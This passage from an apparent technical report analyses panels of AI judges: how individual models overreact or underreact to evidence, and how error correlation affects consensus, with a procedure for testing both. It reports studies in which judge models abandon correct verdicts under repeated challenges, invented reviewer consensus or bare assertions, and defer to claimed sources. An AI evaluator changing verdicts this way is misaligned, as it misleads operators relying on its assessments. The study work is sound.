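However, the AI panel's negative coefficient is sensitive to the parameter values. It becomes +0.04 if v is 2 instead of 1, and +0.10 if θ is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Kohli's count limits how slow a panel can be, but it doesn't determine whether the panel is slow.

#### Thirty-two judges

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested whether a much larger panel would do better. They gave 32 models language problems from the same human-labelled collection. Counting errors as Kohli did, they found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, so more than tripling the number of judges added almost no effective votes.

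They also argue that the number of people a panel is equivalent to depends on what the count is for. The 32 judges matched 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people at reproducing how human opinion divides on each item, and 4.2 to 6.5 people in the variety of their errors. Even varied errors can have a large part in common, though, and averaging removes only the parts that differ.

How slow a panel is depends on the share of a typical judge's variation that survives averaging. Li and colleagues report shares of 43.8%, 33.7% and 35.9% on their three tasks. Inverting these gives about 2.3, 3.0 and 2.8 effective votes. In the example with v = 1 and θ = 0.5, the consensus coefficient would lie between −0.07 and zero, so the panel's gain would be close to right, but only by accident.

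The choice of judges can matter more than their number. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones raised the variety of errors by 25 to 56% and the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The replaced judges had individually ranked between first and sixth, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. The strongest judges were partly redundant, so a team that picks its panel from the top of a leaderboard may get fewer effective votes than it could have.

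#### Why error correlations are only a stand-in

Neither study measured how judges respond to new evidence. The judges read each item once and labeled it, so the correlation is between their classification errors. The condition depends on how correlated the noise is in judges' readings of a test log, and that correlation could be higher or lower.

The correlation between judges' readings could be higher than the correlation between their errors, because scoring a reading only as right or wrong discards information. If a judge errs whenever an underlying continuous reading crosses a cut-off, and the readings are normally distributed, an error correlation of 0.39 implies a correlation of nearly 0.6 between the readings. Nine judges would then have about 1.6 effective votes, and the consensus coefficient in the example would be about −0.18.

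It could be lower because some shared mistakes have nothing to do with new evidence. On the items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 51% of the confusions came from seeing a contradiction where people did not. A shared habit like this would affect a judge's score both before and after it sees the test log, so it would largely cancel out of the revision. Judges that share an overly strict standard for code might still make independent mistakes about what a particular log shows.

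Forecasting studies have a different problem, which is that chance in the events also makes the models' errors correlate. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which by the same formula gives three models about 1.2 effective votes. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster has a large error in the same direction, so some of this correlation would remain even if the models had read the evidence independently. A program that is already written has no such chance in it, so 1.2 is probably too low for a code-review panel.

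The models in that study did share avoidable errors. All three gave probabilities that were too high on average, and the human forecasters on the same platform were much more accurate. The models had only the question and its background text, while the people could follow the news.

### What can differ when every judge reads the same prompt

Economic forecasters have different clients, contacts and statistical models. The judges on an AI panel usually receive the same instructions, program and log, so it is not obvious where they would get private information. Bordalo and colleagues note that their model works equally well when information is public but takes effort to process, because people who attend to different parts of it end up with different signals.

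A difference between judges counts as private information if it helps to predict the program's true quality once we know the other judges' scores. Otherwise it is noise or a fixed bias. Only private information can make the panel slow in the way the condition describes. To see why, suppose every judge extracts the same signal from the log, with a noise variance of 1, and applies the ideal gain of one half. Also suppose that random variation with a variance of 0.25 enters each judge's new score, while its old score stays fixed. The individual coefficient is −0.33, the same as for the overreacting judges above. The consensus coefficient is −0.05 for nine judges, and it approaches zero as the panel grows but never becomes positive.

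Two panels can therefore have the same individual coefficient for different reasons. In one, the judges exaggerate separate pieces of evidence, and the consensus may be slow. In the other, the judges weigh shared evidence correctly but report it erratically, and the consensus is about right.

#### Attention and training

Differences in attention are the hardest to classify. In a long log, one judge may give most weight to a failed test near the top and another to a memory warning near the end. If both observations bear on quality, each judge has evidence that the other missed. The same judge might notice the warning on one run and the failed test on the next, so variation between runs is not always noise. Averaging several runs of one model could therefore pool real information, but it just removes noise when the runs list the same faults and differ only in whether the model writes 6 or 7.

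Run-to-run variation can also be small. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers of particular companies and rate their optimism about the economy. They sent each of 6,075 requests three times. Only about 4% of the variance in the answers came from repetition, and the rest came from differences between requests. Their task involves much less reading than a review of a long log, so the figure may not hold for code.

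Differences in training give judges different background knowledge. A judge whose training text included the manual for an obscure software library may recognise a misuse that the others overlook, and this knowledge is private information. A tendency to score every program harshly is a fixed bias and gives the panel no information about a particular one. Large models may differ only modestly in what they know. Spiro suggests that models err together because their training text overlaps, developers train them on similar human feedback, and their architectures are alike, but the study does not separate these causes.

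#### Retrieval, tools and context limits

Retrieval creates private information more reliably. In the system that *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes, several agents each research a question separately before giving a probability, and one may find a report that the others never see. If the system only averaged the probabilities, the report would change only one of the probabilities being averaged. A supervising model therefore examines the agents' reasoning, looks for disagreements and can run further searches to resolve them, so one agent's finding can affect the whole forecast. Some differences between the agents are noise, however, since the developers also found individual runs unstable.

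Tools have the same effect when judges use them differently. A judge that runs the program on an unusual input and sees it crash has evidence the others could not get by rereading. If every judge runs the same test suite, the result is public and no judge gains private information.

Context limits, which cap how much text a model can take in, can make a panel slow only if they affect judges differently. Suppose a log is too long, and one judge receives the first half while another receives the second. Each has evidence that the other lacks, so the average of their scores may be slow. If the software cuts the log at the same point for everyone, the panel may be badly wrong, but it is not slow, because no judge had the missing evidence.

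By this reasoning, a panel is least likely to be slow when its judges read one short prompt without tools, and most likely to be slow when its members investigate separately and then average their scores. But working separately does not guarantee independent errors. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) compared four AI agents that estimated official economic statistics shortly before their release. Each agent had its own pattern of error, but on headline inflation their errors were mostly shared.

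### The missing measurement

No published study appears to report both the individual and the consensus coefficient for a panel of language models. Several come close, but all of them concern economic expectations rather than the grading of other models' work.

The evidence is clearest for individual overreaction. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) gave a language model a forecasting experiment designed for people and ran the same regression of errors on revisions. The slope was significantly negative in all six versions of the task. The experiment used a single model, so it could not test whether a panel's consensus would be slow.

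Bybee (2023), in *The Ghost in the Machine*, comes closer to studying a consensus. Bybee sampled 300 *Wall Street Journal* articles from each month and showed GPT-3.5 one headline at a time, asking whether the news would raise or lower inflation, output and other variables. The consensus was the share of answers predicting a rise minus the share predicting a fall. This setup resembles a panel whose members each hold one piece of private information, which is the arrangement most likely to make a consensus slow.

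The regressions in that study, however, describe human forecasters. Bybee found that the part of the professionals' consensus revisions that moved with the GPT-3.5 answers showed the usual underreaction, meaning that people revised too little. This does not show that the average of the model's own answers was slow. There were also no individual revisions by the model to test, because each request concerned a single headline.

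*Bridging Expectation Signals* (2026) gave language models both private and public news. In 720 trials, a model playing a householder or a chief executive received one signal about its own income or profits and another about national growth. The experiment estimated how much weight the models gave each signal. This could show whether models favour private news, but their errors could not be calculated because the people and firms were invented and had no real outcomes.

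#### Simulated panels of forecasters

*Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete simulated panel. The researchers collected the education, jobs, employers and locations of real participants in the survey and had GPT-4o mini play each one. For every quarter from 1999 to 2023, the simulated forecasters predicted more than 20 economic variables up to four quarters ahead. Both regressions need this kind of data, but the published comparisons cover the accuracy, medians and spread of the forecasts. A separate summary by Hansen and colleagues lists revision dynamics among the features of the human survey that the simulation reproduces, but it gives neither coefficient.

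In this design, scattered information is unlikely to slow the panel, because every simulated forecaster received the same economic data and the same median forecasts from the previous survey, and the same model wrote every answer. Only the biography and random variation differed. When Hansen and colleagues removed the biographies, accuracy usually changed little. Removing both the economic data and the previous medians increased errors by 53% for output four quarters ahead and more than sevenfold for the current quarter.

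The panel could still be slow because the prompt gives each simulated forecaster last quarter's human consensus, which is itself often slow. Forecasters that stay close to that consensus would share some of its slowness, and adding more of them would not change that. Anyone who found a positive consensus coefficient in this panel would need to rule out this explanation before attributing the coefficient to private information.

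Later simulations support the view that such panels behave much like one forecaster. Graham and colleagues compared the spread of simulated and real officers' answers in each quarter. The simulated spread was only 26% of the human spread when the prompt contained none of a person's earlier answers, and 90% when it included them. Those earlier answers mostly indicate how optimistic a person tends to be, which helps the model imitate the person but adds little private information about the economy. The simulated average also varied more from quarter to quarter than the human average, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points against 6.7, which does not look like a slow consensus. This variation cannot show overreaction either, because an optimism rating has no correct value.

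Rillo (2025), in *Representative Agents in Disguise*, gave simulated consumers local news as well as individual biographies to create differences between them, but this was not enough to make one model behave like a varied population. Some real consumers remained more pessimistic than others for months. The simulated consumers mostly changed from month to month, and stable differences between individuals were small.

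Rillo also found a problem with calculating the missing coefficients from historical simulations. When a model was told to use only what was known before June 2019, up to 95.6% of its responses about future risks mentioned terms related to COVID-19. A model trained on later events can make revisions that look better informed than the evidence it was given allows, which would distort both slopes. Hansen and colleagues found that their model recalled the official figures poorly when asked directly, but a model that can't recall the figures can still have learned from its training data that a recession followed. Newly written programs are safer for the test because their faults cannot have been in the judges' training data.

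## How single AI evaluators respond to new evidence

The premise that each member of a panel overreacts comes from studies of people, and for language models it holds only under some conditions. A model that forecast artificial data overreacted in every version of one experiment, and AI judges often abandon correct verdicts when someone objects. But models also stick to a first answer they can see, and judges reject well-sourced facts that contradict what they learned in training. Nobody appears to have published a coefficient for how strongly individual judges respond to new evidence when assessing another model's work. Experiments on forecasters and chat assistants fill part of that gap, but how well their results transfer to judges is uncertain.

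### A language model as forecaster

*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* measures an individual coefficient most directly. It gave the open-weight chat model Qwen3-32B a forecasting experiment that Afrouzi and colleagues had designed for people. In each round, the model received the latest 40 values of an artificial series and forecast the next two. When the next value appeared, it forecast the next two again. This produced two forecasts of the same number, one round apart, and the revision is the difference between them.

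The series differed in persistence, the fraction of each value that carries over to the next. A series with a persistence of 0 has no pattern, and the best forecast is always its long-run average of zero. A series with a persistence of 1 is a random walk, and the best forecast is its latest value. These are the individual coefficients for four of the six levels tested:

| Persistence | Plain prompt | Told to be a rational investor | Warned about extrapolating | After fine-tuning |
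|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.472 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.391 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.311 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.255 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

All the coefficients in the first three columns of results differ significantly from zero at the 1% level, but none of the coefficients for the fine-tuned evaluators do, even at the 10% level.

A forecaster who moved about 35% further than the news justified would produce a coefficient of −0.26. The −0.456 can't be converted in the same way, because no revision is justified for a patternless series. The model's one-step forecasts for that series should all have been zero, but their standard deviation was 18.9, almost as large as the series' own 20. If successive forecasts scatter around zero like this, independently of each other, the slope would be about −0.44, because part of each revision only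 removes the previous forecast's error. A coefficient can therefore look moderate even when every revision is unwarranted.

Changing the instructions helped only a little. Telling the model it was a sophisticated rational investor made almost no difference. Defining extrapolation and telling the model to avoid it cut the coefficient by about 40% for random walks but by only 4% for the patternless series.

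Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired output, worked much better. The researchers used about 30,000 examples from separate series, each paired with the mathematically best forecast, and trained a small set of added weights while keeping the original weights unchanged. The coefficients then fell close to zero on series outside the training data. However, the regression tests only the later of the two forecasts. For the patternless series, the fine-tuned model's two-step forecasts still averaged 6, with a standard deviation of 12.

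The same method gave a less clear result on real data. When Qwen3-32B forecast monthly returns for large American companies, each extra percentage point of return in the previous month raised its forecast by 0.39 points, while the actual return fell by about 0.05 points. After fine-tuning on returns from 2001 to 2011, each extra point lowered the model's forecasts for 2016 to 2024 by 0.12 points, which was in the right direction but more than twice the actual reversal. Reversals may have been stronger in the training years, or the training may have overcorrected.

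These experiments show that a language model can overreact even when there is no person to please. Noise in the model's readings explains little of this overreaction, because the model ran at its most deterministic setting. But the model was extending rows of numbers, a very different task from assessing a program, and it was not shown an earlier verdict of its own.

### Evidence and pressure

This experiment used data, but most experiments on judges use objections, which may or may not be evidence. An objection is evidence of a fault if the reviewer objects only to faulty programs. If the reviewer objects to every verdict, right or wrong, the objection is only pressure, however confident it sounds. Many real objections combine evidence and pressure, such as a sound argument made in an insistent tone. Repeating an objection word for word adds pressure but no evidence.

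A judge can't always tell whether a message contains real evidence. "Three independent reviewers disagree" would be strong evidence if it were true. An experimenter who made up the reviewers knows that the message is worthless, but the judge does not. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) therefore assesses a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, whether or not the new answer turns out to be right. By that standard, a judge that changes its answer because of invented reviewers may be updating reasonably on a false premise. This is still a problem for the operator if the person or system under review can write such messages.

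In the cleanest tests, researchers either change the wording while keeping the evidence fixed or state how strong the evidence is. They have run both kinds of test on chat assistants.

#### The same answer in different words

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight chat models multiple-choice questions and then confronted each with a different answer from another model. They chose the cases so that the first answer was right in 40 to 50% of them, depending on the model. Whenever it was wrong, the other answer was right. These are the average rates at which the models adopted the other answer:

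| How the other answer arrived | All cases | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the first answer, for the model to choose between | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| As a follow-up message with full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| As a follow-up message with only the letter, in neutral wording | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| As a follow-up message stating what the answer should be | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

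Wording alone can turn underreaction into overreaction. The last two messages contain the same information, a single letter, but the models adopted the other answer 84.5% of the time when the message simply asserted it and 24.1% of the time when it didn't. The other answer was right in 50 to 60% of cases, so the first rate is too high and the second is probably too low. The models also adopted the other answer more often after the bare assertion than after a full argument.

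Showing the two answers side by side produced the largest net gain in accuracy. In that format, the models adopted the other answer 24.6 percentage points more often when the first was wrong than when it was right. The difference was 17.1 points for the bare assertion. Unlike the other models, GPT-4o mini adopted the other answer more often in the side-by-side format than after a fully argued follow-up.

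#### Advice of stated strength

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small chat model. They asked it to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then told it that another model had given the same answer or the opposite one. The researchers invented this adviser and set its answers. They also gave Gemma the adviser's supposed accuracy, between 50% and 100%, so they could compare each of Gemma's updates with the Bayesian one. They calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, after adjusting them to match its actual accuracy.

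When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence, on average, 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. At 2.58 times the proper change, its confidence would fall to about 37%, and it would switch. Agreement moved Gemma's confidence 1.1 times as far as it should have, which is close to the correct amount.

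Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight at every level of adviser accuracy. It switched more often than not when its initial confidence was below 77% for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 92% for one with 60%, and 96% for one with 70%. A Bayesian would switch only when its own confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy, so the right thresholds were 50%, 60% and 70%. With two options, advice that is right 50% of the time carries no information and should change nothing. More accurate advisers did change more answers. Some of the switching was noise, since the published averages imply that about 12% of answers changed when the model received no advice.

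Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight. These chat models were answering geography questions, so the figure of 2.58 is not an estimate for judges reading test logs. It may still be worth checking judges for the same asymmetry, because a log that contradicts a judge's first impression of a program could produce a much larger error than one that confirms it.

### Judges under challenge

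Two studies put pressure on models acting as judges. In Dutta and Moharir's stress test, challenges overturned 49% of the verdicts of two GPT-4o judges, while a neutral request to reconsider changed none of 200 verdicts. The reversals therefore came from something in the challenges rather than from instability alone.

Those challenges overturned 45% of the verdicts that agreed with human preferences and 54% of those that did not. Because about two thirds of the original verdicts had agreed with human preferences, most of the changes were for the worse. A judge that changed its verdict only when the alternative had become more likely to be right would correct more mistakes than it introduced, so by that standard these judges overreacted.

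In the milder version of the test, the favoured answer did not depend on the first verdict, and 19% of verdicts changed. The judges ended up on the favoured answer no more often than after a neutral request, so they must have moved away from it about as often as towards it. This suggests that a challenge partly works as a signal that something is wrong with the current verdict, whatever answer it recommends. The result is hard to reconcile with the first test, where every challenge opposed the verdict and about half succeeded, which should have meant a clear shift towards the favoured answer here as well.

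In a separate sequence of three challenges, 10% of verdicts differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39% after an appeal to authority and 19% after an argument. Many verdicts therefore returned to the original by the end, and recording only the last one would have missed most of the changes.

#### Nine models and fourteen tasks

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, is the broadest test. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI judged whether requests were unsafe, whether text was toxic or written by an AI, and how political answers hedged or refused. The researchers picked mostly borderline items, then challenged each verdict for up to ten turns with mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to experts or an invented consensus of reviewers. In another condition, a second language model read the conversation and wrote each new challenge.

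Rerunning the same input, adding random characters to the prompt or swapping the order of arguments changed 2 to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. A single scripted challenge changed 32% of GPT-5's verdicts but only 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest verdicts on reruns, 2%, but changed 44% under sustained pressure. An operator who has measured only the variation on reruns therefore knows little about how much a judge will change its verdicts when someone disagrees.

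The repeated challenges come close to isolating the effect of pressure, since the tenth copy of a message adds no new information. Mild doubt changed 14% of yes-or-no verdicts on the first turn, and 27% had changed by the tenth. With the invented consensus, the share rose from 32% to 44%. The adaptive persuader had a larger effect over time, and about half of the verdicts had changed by the tenth turn. Its later messages could contain new arguments, however, so some of those changes might have been justified.

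The results suggest that when evaluators changed their labels under pressure, the changes mostly did not improve accuracy. On the tasks with known answers, 56 to 63% of the changes under scripted pressure moved away from the correct label, and the adaptive persuader raised this to 70%. Only three of the 60 combinations of task, scale and type of challenge produced significantly more corrections than new mistakes.

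Several features of the design affect how to read these rates:

- On an unselected sample from one of the safety datasets, scripted pressure changed 5 to 13 percentage points fewer verdicts than on the borderline items.
- Scores from 1 to 5 looked steadier than yes-or-no verdicts early on, but a score had to move by at least two points to count as a change.
- The three judges that ran with extended reasoning switched on were also the three that kept their verdicts most often. They came from only two companies, so reasoning may not be the cause. Within one family, though, Grok 4.1 kept 81% of its verdicts with reasoning and 65% without.

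The changes were concentrated on items where the nine judges had disagreed before any challenge, which may be the most useful finding for someone running a panel. Dutta and Moharir found the same with their two judges, whose verdicts changed 75% of the time when they had initially disagreed and 43% when they had agreed. Pressure therefore does the most damage where the panel's vote is already close and a few changed verdicts can reverse the result.

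### Who offers the evidence

Models may defer to users because developers train them on human approval. If that were the whole explanation, deference might disappear when a model acts as a judge in an automated pipeline, where it has no user to please. Shapira and colleagues tested this on two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). The models answered difficult multiple-choice questions after reading a claim that favoured a wrong option.

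The models adopted the false answer more often when an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool supplied it than when the user did, and more often as the source's stated record of accuracy rose. When the user and a credible source gave different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers chose the source's more often. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the reply made little difference. Models therefore seem likely to keep deferring to claims in the prompt when they serve on automated panels, where other software reads the output.

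An evaluator should react more strongly to a more credible source, and both Claude models did, but it is harder to say how strong the reaction should be. On a set of questions where the suggestion was right half the time, Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from sources described as reliable. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. If the descriptions are taken at face value, Sonnet 5 gave a user's unsupported opinion far too much weight, while Opus 5 gave a reliable source far too little. Opus 5 would therefore have scored better on a test that used only unsupported opinions, and Sonnet 5 on one that used only reliable sources.

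The same link appeared when the researchers tried to make models defer less to users, since their interventions also made the models less responsive to credible corrections. A judge may therefore resist pressure well because it changes its judgments little in response to any input.

### When the earlier verdict is visible

In the geography experiment, the experimenters could also control whether Gemma saw its own first answer. They either left it in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". Hiding it changed the direction of the error:

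| Second request | Answer changed, first answer hidden | Answer changed, first answer visible | Confidence compared with the Bayesian level, hidden | Confidence compared with the Bayesian level, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% | 30 points too low | 9 points too high |
| No advice | about 12% | 0% | about right | 21 points too high |

Opposing advice made Gemma lose far too much confidence in the first answer when it could not see that answer. The same advice left Gemma slightly too confident when the answer was visible, so its confidence had changed too little overall. Seeing the answer added 21 points of confidence even without any other new information.

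Kumaran and colleagues checked several explanations. Gemma was not just copying, because it rejected about three quarters of the wrong answers they substituted for correct ones on trivial questions. The effect also persisted when the prompt contained all the facts needed to answer. But it vanished when they labelled the visible answer as another model's, so it depended on the answer being labelled as Gemma's own. With the other model's label, the answer changed in 33% of cases when it was visible and 31% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference.

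A judge can give a second assessment by rereading everything afresh or by updating its earlier score, which it is shown. If judges behave like Gemma, they risk overreacting under the first method when new evidence contradicts their earlier view, and they update too slowly under the second. Showing a judge its old score as though it came from a colleague might avoid its attachment to that score, but nobody seems to have tried this with a panel of judges. The Martingale Score tests for this kind of attachment by measuring whether beliefs keep drifting in the direction they already lean.

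The two biases may also hide each other. A judge that overweights contradiction by a factor of two, and is also attached to its visible verdict, can have an individual coefficient near zero and look well calibrated until someone changes the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma still gave opposing advice twice its proper weight when its own answer was visible, after they subtracted the boost from seeing that answer.

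### Conflict with trained knowledge

Evidence can also run up against what a judge learned in training. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, used language-model judges as gatekeepers that decided which claims another model should learn. Some of the true claims were new facts about invented people. Others were updates, in which a real fact had supposedly changed. The prompt stated that any source it supplied was correct. Two small judges accepted these shares of the true claims:

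| Claim | Phi-4, with source | Phi-4, without source | Llama 3.2 3B, with source | Llama 3.2 3B, without source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact about an invented person | 99% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Update to a known fact | 30% | 4% | 40% | 1% |

A source raised Phi-4's acceptance rate by 99 percentage points when the model had no prior knowledge of the matter and by 26 points when it did. The gap was smaller for the weaker Llama judge, with increases of 65 points without prior knowledge and 39 with it. Both judges accepted at most 6% of the lies about known facts.

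The updates were invented changes to real facts, so a judge with accurate knowledge had some reason to doubt them. It should still have trusted an accurate source, given how the prompt described it. The experiment compared claims with and without a source and did not ask a judge to revise an earlier verdict on the same claim, so it measures how much weight a source received but gives no individual coefficient. Larger judges may behave differently, but the shortfall is large enough to make underreaction a real possibility wherever evidence contradicts training. In code review, this is likely to happen when a software library has changed since the judge was trained. The judge may keep rejecting a program that uses a new command because it learned the old one in training, even when a test log shows that the new one works.

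#### Evidence on both sides

Models can also fail in a related way within a single verdict, by picking one side when the evidence is mixed. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four recent models 150 claims for which human annotators had found evidence both for and against. The instructions explained when to use the verdict "conflicting" and gave three examples, but the models still declared the claim supported or refuted in 21–48% of cases. When the instructions only named the four possible verdicts, the rates rose to 59–64%.

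Two of the judges could recognise the conflict that their verdicts had ignored. When Xu asked them in a fresh conversation whether the evidence had two sides, they said it did for about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong in this way. They said the same for less than 12% of the claims on which they had correctly given a one-sided verdict.

This could equally be underreaction to the weaker side of the evidence or overreaction to the stronger side, because nobody recorded the judges' verdicts before they saw either side. The judges also gave one-sided verdicts when the evidence was insufficient, and on a second dataset three of the four did so more often with insufficient evidence than with conflicting evidence. A general reluctance to give an undecided verdict would explain both results. If that is the cause, asking for a probability might reveal a response to the evidence that a forced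 label hides. The judges on a panel may therefore all give confident verdicts even though each could have identified the evidence against its own.

### How much overreaction a slow panel allows

The panel calculations gave each member a single degree of overreaction, θ, but the experiments suggest that a model's overreaction varies. It depends on whether the evidence contradicts or confirms the model's earlier answer, whether the model sees that answer, and what it already knows.

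Those differences matter because members can overreact while their consensus lags only if θ falls within a narrow range. When a judge's reading noise has the same variance as true quality (v = 1), the consensus of a panel with the 2.18 effective votes that Kohli measured lags only if θ is below about 0.37. If the noise variance is twice as large, the limit is about 0.56. The consensus also overreacts when θ is above the limit, and both the members and the consensus underreact when θ is below zero.

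Qwen's coefficient for random walks corresponds to a θ of 0.35, just inside the range. Gemma's reaction to opposing advice when its first answer was hidden corresponds to a θ of about 1.6. A panel of such judges with 2.18 effective votes would overreact however noisy their readings were. When Gemma could see its first answer, its net movement was too small, so its θ was negative. The same model given the same advice could therefore belong to a panel that overreacts or to one that is sluggish throughout, depending on one line of the prompt.

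These comparisons come from forecasting and geography questions, and judges reading real logs could fall anywhere in the range. Overreaction is a reasonable first guess when a judge rereads a case without seeing its old score and the new evidence contradicts its earlier view. It is a poor guess when the judge can see its own verdict or when the evidence conflicts with what it learned in training. An operator who pools all these cases into one regression may get a coefficient near zero even though the judge overreacts in some cases and underreacts in others.

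## How to test a panel for both failures

An operator who knows the right answer to each case can test both the members and the consensus with one set of records. The operator shows the panel each case in stages, records every judge's score at every stage, and regresses errors on revisions, once for the individual scores and once for the consensus. The main danger is that reading noise can give a negative coefficient to judges that respond perfectly to evidence.

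### The procedure

1. Choose cases with known answers. For code review, these could be newly written programs, some with planted faults, in about the proportion the panel meets in its real work. Settle the true values with evidence that the judges will not see. Don't pick cases because the panel first got them wrong, since any judge would look too slow on those.
2. Release the evidence in stages, such as the specification and program, then half of the test log, then the other half. The logs should mislead about as often as they do in real use.
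3. Record every member's score before and after each stage, along with the consensus. Ask for a probability or a score on a fine scale, because pass-or-fail verdicts hide most revisions. Send each request in a new conversation, unless the working panel lets judges see their old scores.
4. Include some stages with no new evidence and some with irrelevant evidence, such as a log of tests that every program passes.
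5. Run both regressions on the stages with real evidence.
6. Cluster the standard errors by case and by evaluator. This allows for mistakes that several judges make on one program and for mistakes that one judge makes on many.

Both regressions use the economists' formula. The individual one pools all the judges' scores but gives each judge a separate constant.

In the stages without real evidence, the right revision is zero, so the operator can spot a fault without knowing the true value. If scores rise on average after an irrelevant log, the judges are responding to the presence of a log rather than its content. Scores can also drift when nothing has been added. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one conversation. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.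 An operator who asked for both scores in one conversation could mistake this drift for a response to the log.

These stages stay out of the main regressions because they would distort the slope. When nothing new arrives, each revision is the difference between two draws of reading noise, so the individual coefficient is −0.5 however small the noise is.

Clustering matters because 100 programs and nine judges give 900 rows for each stage but far fewer independent observations, since one odd program can mislead all nine judges. Nine judges are also too few for clustering by judge to be reliable. A reasonable alternative is to resample whole programs, keeping all nine judges' rows for each program together, and to treat the result as a finding about these nine judges only.

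Smaller effects take more programs to detect. In the idealised panels used here, 100 programs would be ample for a consensus coefficient of +0.58, giving a standard error of about 0.08. The overreacting panel with 2.18 effective votes had a coefficient of −0.09, and an operator would need about 400 programs for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero.

### Reading the two coefficients

| Individual coefficient | Consensus coefficient | Plain reading | What to rule out first |
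|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Positive | Members move too far, consensus too little | Reading noise |
| Negative | Negative | Both move too far | Reading noise that the whole panel shares |
| Positive | Positive | Both move too little | A reference judge that shares the panel's errors |
| Positive | Negative | Members move too little, consensus too far | Lasting leniency or severity, or a consensus that is not an average |

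The last combination should be rare when the consensus is a plain average, because averaging normally raises the coefficient. It can occur when judges start far apart and the evidence brings them together. A coefficient that is not statistically distinguishable from zero does not belong in any row.

A single slope can also hide two opposite errors. In *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes*, Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar (2022) studied 63,601 consensus forecasts of company revenue. Analysts adjusted their forecasts too little after ordinary news and too much after extreme news. The researchers suggest this happens because analysts apply one simple rule to every change in sales, even though extreme changes are often temporary.

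Test logs could produce the same pattern. If every test fails, the cause may be a broken test environment rather than a terrible program, so the largest revisions may be the least justified. Before relying on the slope, the operator should group revisions by size and check the average error in each group.

### How reading noise imitates overreaction

Suppose program quality varies around the panel's starting score with a variance of 1. Nine judges interpret the test log with independent errors, also with a variance of 1, and each judge would make the same error if run again. The ideal gain is one half, and every judge uses it. However, each score a judge reports, before or after seeing the log, also contains fresh reading noise with a variance of 0.25.

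Reading noise that raises a judge's second score raises the revision and lowers the error by the same amount, so the error and revision have a covariance of −0.25. Without the noise, the covariance would be zero. The variance of the revision is 1, with 0.5 from the log and 0.25 from each of the two scores. The individual coefficient is therefore −0.25.

Averaging nine scores cuts the variance of the reading noise to about 0.028. The covariance between the consensus error and revision is then 0.194, and the variance of the revision is 0.333, so the consensus coefficient is about +0.58. The panel shows the economists' pattern of negative individual and positive consensus coefficients, even though no judge overreacts. The consensus really is slow, because each judge reacts only to its own interpretation of the log. Reading noise makes it look less slow, since the consensus coefficient would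 be +0.80 without the noise.

#### Noise in human surveys

Economists have the same problem. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, give the general formula for forecasters whose true coefficient is zero:

individual coefficient = −(noise variance) × (1 − φ) / (variance of revisions)

Here φ is the correlation between the noise in one forecast and the noise in the next. With φ at zero, a noise variance of 0.25 and a revision variance of 1, the formula gives the −0.25 found above.

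To measure the noise, Juodis and Kučinskas looked for a few common influences that could explain how each person's inflation forecasts moved over time, and treated the rest of the movement as noise. This noise made up 10 to 30% of the mean squared error. Averaging it away accounted for 20 to 60% of the consensus's accuracy advantage over individuals.

They then asked whether noise alone could explain the individual coefficients, which ranged from −0.32 to −0.36 across four forecast horizons. If φ is zero, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.82 to 0.94 percentage points to produce these coefficients. The noise they found was at least that large at three of the four horizons. They still conclude that the overreaction is probably genuine, because some of the noise is likely to be in forecasters' beliefs rather than in how the survey records them. That is plausible, but forecasts alone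 can't show how much of the noise comes from each source.

Noise in beliefs could also cause the pattern. Sung's *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise* argues that random errors in processing new information and in remembering old information can together explain why individuals revise too much and the consensus too little. In an AI panel, if the operator runs each judge once and uses that score, scores that have just risen really will be too high on average. The remedy is to average more runs. Telling the judges to respond less to evidence would leave the noise in place and make a slow consensus slower.

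#### How noisy AI judges are

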